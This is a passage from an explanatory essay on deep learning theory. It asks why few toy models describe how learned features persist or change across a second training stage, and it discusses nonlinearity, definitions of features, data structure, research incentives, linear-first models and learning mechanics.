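The second term comes from the square, and it requires a new average, E[x⁴]. Suppose E[x²] = 1 in two data sets. In one, every input is 1 or −1, so E[x⁴] = 1. In the other, the inputs follow a normal distribution, so E[x⁴] = 3. At w = 0.5, the weight rises at a rate of 0.25 on the first data set and falls at a rate of 0.25 on the second. E[x²], which was enough for the linear network, therefore doesn't determine even the direction of change here. For most nonlinear neurons, no short list of averages is enough to determine how the weight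 changes.

Averages over weights cause a similar problem. Suppose we train many copies of this neuron from different starting weights and want to follow only their average weight, ⟨w⟩. Without the square, d⟨w⟩/dt = (1 − ⟨w⟩)E[x²], whose only unknown is ⟨w⟩. With the square, the equation for ⟨w⟩ also contains ⟨w³⟩. The equation for ⟨w³⟩ contains ⟨w⁵⟩, the next contains ⟨w⁷⟩, and so on without end, so no finite set of these equations is closed.

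Assuming normally distributed inputs solves the problem with the data, because E[x⁴] is then always 3 times the square of E[x²], and similar rules give the higher averages. The overlap equations for teacher-student networks depend on this, so they require unstructured inputs. For very wide networks, mean-field theory follows the whole distribution of the neurons' weights instead of a list of averages, but the resulting equation usually has to be solved on a computer.

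Nam and colleagues suggest treating nonlinearity as a small correction to a solved linear model, as physicists often do. We can test this by multiplying the neuron's squared term by ε and using normal inputs with E[x²] = 1. The weight settles where 1 − w = 6ε²w³, and the simplest correction gives w ≈ 1 − 6ε². In this example, the method works only if the neuron is nearly linear. At ε = 0.1 it gives 0.94, close to the true value of 0.95, but at ε = 1 it gives −5, while the true value is 0.45.

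### Why a second stage is harder

Nonlinearity cannot fully explain why so few such models exist, because the reading list includes 26 works on models that are nonlinear in both the data and the weights. Simon and colleagues complain that each of these models isolates one mechanism and that no general framework connects them. Something else must explain why so few of them include a change of task.

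One likely reason so few such models exist is that a second training stage has to start from the weights the first stage produced. According to the survey, exact solutions for linear networks usually assume carefully chosen initial weights, but theorists can choose them only for the first stage. If the new task has different modes, the separate equations for each mode fail when the second stage begins, even though every neuron is linear.

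The second stage could also turn out to be easier than the first. The survey cites recent evidence that fine-tuning a language model changes its weights so little that the network is almost linear in them. If θ₀ stands for the pretrained weights, the output is then approximately

f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

where ∇f is the list of slopes of the output, one per weight. Training this model on a squared error is ordinary linear regression, which theorists can solve. But pretraining fixes the features in this model, and fine-tuning only changes how the network combines them. It can represent forgetting caused by conflicting rules, as in Shan and colleagues' theory, but not a feature that a new task erases or reshapes.

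Telgarsky writes in his slides that interesting tools for analysing feature learning are missing, and that the only general tool describes networks that learn no features. His example is a task whose label is the product of two inputs, each positive or negative, so neither input alone predicts the label. Margalit Glasgow proved in 2024 that a two-layer ReLU network can learn this task from fewer examples than its linearised version needs. The proof fails with standard initial weights or when the label is the product of three inputs.

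### No agreed quantity to follow

To say that a feature persisted, researchers need a rule for recognising it later. Simon and colleagues report that theorists still dispute what feature learning means, and agree only that it requires a network's hidden activity for a given input to change from its initial value.

Whether a feature survives training can depend on how "feature" is defined. Suppose two hidden neurons respond to a canary with activity (1, 0) and to a salmon with (0, 1). Later training rotates these responses by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and adjusts the output weights to keep every output the same. If a feature is whatever a single neuron detects, both features have disappeared, because each neuron now responds to both animals, but if a feature is a pattern of distances between responses, nothing has changed. The rotation also meets the theorists' minimum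 condition for feature learning, even though the network has learned nothing.

Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of trained networks, usually start from the working assumptions that features correspond to directions in a network's activity, that circuits occupy particular components, that each feature matters for only a few inputs, and that complex computations combine simpler ones. Simon and colleagues want a theory of when these assumptions hold. Until such a theory exists, each assumption gives researchers a different quantity to track.

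The gridworld experiments suggest that this matters in practice, since one measurement showed no clear trace of an earlier phase and another showed a difference in the unexpected direction. The survey describes a similar problem with claims that separately trained networks converge on the same representations, because the apparent convergence depends on how researchers measure similarity.

Structure has no general definition, but researchers can define it within a toy model, for example as a set of modes in a linear network, or as the match between the student's neurons and the teacher's in a teacher-student model. The lack of a general definition has therefore not stopped anyone from building a model of how structure changes. It does make it harder to compare the models, or to find the same structure in a large network.

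### Data without a simple description

The no-free-lunch theorem implies that no learning method does well on every possible data set, so any explanation of why networks succeed has to refer to the structure of real data. Nobody has a simple mathematical description of that structure. Simon and colleagues illustrate this by asking the reader to write a formula that tells dogs from cats using an image's pixel values.

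Theorists know some regularities in natural data. A few words are very common and most are rare, in roughly the same proportions across many languages. Images and sounds have structure at many scales, and images and text combine small parts into larger ones. The survey cites a 2025 study that predicts learning curves for simple models from raw data statistics, and a 2026 study that derives the rate at which language models improve with more data from the statistics of language. Both studies concern learning from one body of data.

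When the training data changes, a theory must also describe how the old and new data sets are related. In a linear network with 100 modes and aligned initial weights, 100 strengths are enough to predict the first stage. If the second data set has 100 different modes, describing how each new input pattern overlaps with each old one takes up to 10,000 numbers. The output patterns take up to 10,000 more. Many toy models are built to avoid this. Lee, Goldt and Saxe, for example, needed only one number to describe the similarity between two teachers. No equivalent is known for the relation between web text and a set of graded maths problems.

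Researchers can sometimes measure how two data sets are related without fully describing either one. Shan and colleagues calculated two measures of task similarity from real images and used them to predict forgetting accurately. The data explanation is therefore weaker for small image tasks, but it is plausible for language models, where nobody has a comparable measure.

### What researchers chose to study

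Early learning theorists asked which functions a network can represent. Later theorists asked when a model trained on a limited sample will do well on new data, and whether training will reach a good solution. A typical answer to the first of these later questions is a guaranteed limit on the gap between the error on the training examples and the error on new examples from the same source. This guarantee can be stated without describing what the network learned earlier, and it doesn't apply if the source changes.

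The titles on the reading list offer some support for this explanation. Of the 74 works, 15 have generalisation, implicit bias or implicit regularisation in their titles, compared with three that have transfer or fine-tuning. However, titles alone are not enough to establish why theorists preferred those subjects. They may have avoided changes of task because the mathematics was harder, in which case their focus is not a separate explanation.

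*The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'*, a LessWrong post, argues more harshly that classical learning theory has the wrong assumptions and goals, and that a useful theory will probably build on singular learning theory. This would shift attention towards how solutions replace one another, but singular learning theory is a theory of Bayesian learning and could not explain persistence on its own.

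Interpretability research has also produced few toy models of training, for a different reason. Simon and colleagues say the field has mostly described the mechanisms inside trained networks, leaving much to discover about how and why those mechanisms form. They cite Naomi Saphra, who compared this to studying biology without evolution.

Interpretability researchers have paid more attention to finished networks than to training, but there are substantial exceptions. Researchers have followed the modular addition circuit and the rise and fall of in-context learning through training, and developmental interpretability is a research programme devoted to such work. *200 COP in MI: Analysing Training Dynamics*, part of a list of concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability, asks whether deception or a mistaken goal would develop suddenly or gradually. It also asks whether developers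 could steer training away from such failures by adding measurements of a network's internals to the loss.

### What reviewers reward

Simon and colleagues advise newcomers to value simplicity, but warn that in their experience the conference system tends to reward technical complexity. They also describe pressure to attach a practical benefit to scientific papers, and think that doing so usually weakens the science without much affecting practice. A toy model with two weights and no immediate application would be at a disadvantage on both counts.

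Telgarsky agrees that incentives are a problem but describes them differently. In the slides, Telgarsky calls academia slow and averse to risk and asks where anyone can publish a speculative theory of generalisation. Telgarsky also urges senior researchers to state openly what they require of the people they hire and promote, and suggests that conferences should protect less popular topics and slower work.

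Both accounts are testimony from people who know the field well, but neither gives acceptance rates or compares simple submissions with complex ones. Several of the simplest models, including the linear network with prior knowledge and *Get rich quick*, have appeared at leading conferences, so simplicity doesn't rule out publication. Published papers can't show how many submissions reviewers rejected or how many projects researchers never started.

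Incentives are also a poor explanation for why models of change are rarer than other toy models. If reviewers prefer complicated mathematics, that could make simple models scarce in general, but a model with two training stages should still do better with reviewers than a model with one.

### Linear models first

Researchers also disagree about what to do. In a 2025 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Nam and colleagues want researchers to exhaust what multilayer linear models can explain before focusing on nonlinear neurons. Their central idea is that the size of each layer's weights determines how fast the other layers change, as in the product example with two weights. They use this idea to explain sudden gains in ability, the lazy and rich regimes, grokking and neural collapse.

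In neural collapse, a classifier's last hidden layer responds almost identically to all examples of a class late in training, so its activity uses no more directions than there are classes. Nam and colleagues explain this with an informal argument about rank, the number of independent directions a matrix uses. With ten classes, the correct labels have rank 10, and so do the trained output weights. Small initial weights keep the layers balanced, and balanced layers have equal rank. The hidden activity therefore uses at most ten directions, even if the layer has thousands of neurons.

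Their account of grokking compares the target strength S with Σ₀, the overall size of the initial weights on the same scale. In a simplified linear network whose output starts at zero, training multiplies the contribution of the weight pairs that already point the right way by

S/Σ₀ + √(1 + (S/Σ₀)²).

This factor is about 20 if Σ₀ is a tenth of S, so these pairs come to dominate, but about 1.1 if Σ₀ is ten times S, so the features barely change. On this account, grokking occurs when a network starts in the lazy regime, where it memorises, and only later enters the rich regime. Nam and colleagues cite experiments in which scaling down a network's output, which has the same effect as reducing Σ₀, removed the delay for both handwritten digits and modular addition. These results show that the starting scale can control the delay, which is compatible with Varma and colleagues' explanation of which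 circuit the network ends up using once weight decay acts on both.

The best evidence for putting linear models first is an experiment by Nam and others on learning many skills. They gave a linear model a ready-made function for each skill, so it only had to learn how strongly to use each one. Once calibrated on the first skill, it predicted when a two-layer ReLU network, which had to build the skills itself, would learn the rest. The network seems to learn the skills at such different times that they hardly interfere with one another.

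We can learn little from this success about what happens after the first stage of training. All four phenomena can occur within one stage, and the ready-made functions never change, so a later task could not overwrite them. Nam and colleagues accept that some phenomena may require nonlinear neurons. Two neurons in a student network settling on the same role is probably an example. But critical periods might also have seemed to require nonlinearity until Kleinman and colleagues found them in linear networks. Trying the linear model first is a good way to find out which effects need nonlinearity, as long as researchers don't assume that what it leaves out is unimportant.

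### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues expect a broader theory, which they call learning mechanics, that would describe training through a few overall statistics, much as physics describes a gas by its pressure and temperature instead of tracking every molecule. They argue that the long wait for such a theory is no reason to give up, because deep learning's practical success is recent and other sciences took decades to mature. They add that a theory of one part of training can be useful long before anyone can explain a whole language model.

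One of their examples is relevant to persistence, although they don't use it that way. The sharpness of a solution is the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction. When researchers train a typical network with learning rate η, using the full data set at every step, the sharpness rises to about 2/η and then stays near that value. The limit comes from overshooting. In a simple bowl with curvature h, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh, so if h exceeds 2/η, every step lands farther from the bottom than the last.

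In the product example, the sharpness at a solution is u² + v², which is 2 at (1, 1) and 4.25 at (2, 0.5). At a learning rate of 0.6, the limit is 3.33, so gradient descent can stay at the balanced solution, but any small disturbance will drive it away from the unbalanced one. A network that reached (2, 0.5) at a low learning rate would lose that trace of its history if the rate rose to 0.6, even with the same data and no noise. This may be another reason that raising the learning rate repaired most of the damage from blurred images in Pawlak's experiments. The example also suggests that learning mechanics could address persistence if its developers chose to.

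### Whether the mathematics is needed

Some AI safety researchers doubt that elaborate theory is the right remedy. In a LessWrong review of the survey, one critic accepted that some theory of deep learning would emerge but questioned how useful it would be. In the discussion that followed, the critic argued that the insights credited to theory had needed little of its mathematics. For example, the toy models of superposition are mathematically simple, yet they led to interpretability methods that at least one leading AI company uses.

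Within days, the same critic published *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* after rereading the work on infinitely wide networks. In one version of that theory, the network's output is the sum of the contributions of N neurons, divided by √N. With 10,000 neurons, the output changes by 1 if each contribution changes by only 0.01, so the features stay almost fixed. The mean-field version divides by N instead, so each contribution must change by about 1 and the network learns features.

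The first version already applied to deep networks, but the mean-field version covered only two-layer ones. Greg Yang's Tensor Programs extended the mean-field version to deep networks and made both versions special cases of one framework. That framework led to a rule for setting learning rates that lets developers tune a small model and use the same settings for a large one. The critic had credited this to one brilliant person, but found that it built on years of earlier work on how signals pass through random networks. The critic therefore credits the field with cumulative progress and predictions that held up in practice, but still considers theory far from explaining why trained networks generalise or which features they learn.

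The main obstacle to a theory of persistence remains despite that concession, because a rule for learning rates doesn't identify the features that later training might preserve or erase. The critic's original point may be more useful here. If simple models can produce insights without a general theory, researchers don't have to wait for equations that close. Singh and colleagues' small loss function for competing strategies in a transformer is one such model.

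As a compromise, Telgarsky proposes assuming a plausible claim about gradient descent and working out its consequences while others try to prove it. Computer scientists do this with the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which says roughly that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. For a model of change, the assumption could describe the network's state at the end of the first training stage. Anguita and colleagues' theory of fine-tuning suits this approach because it represents everything that fine-tuning inherits from pretraining with one number per feature.
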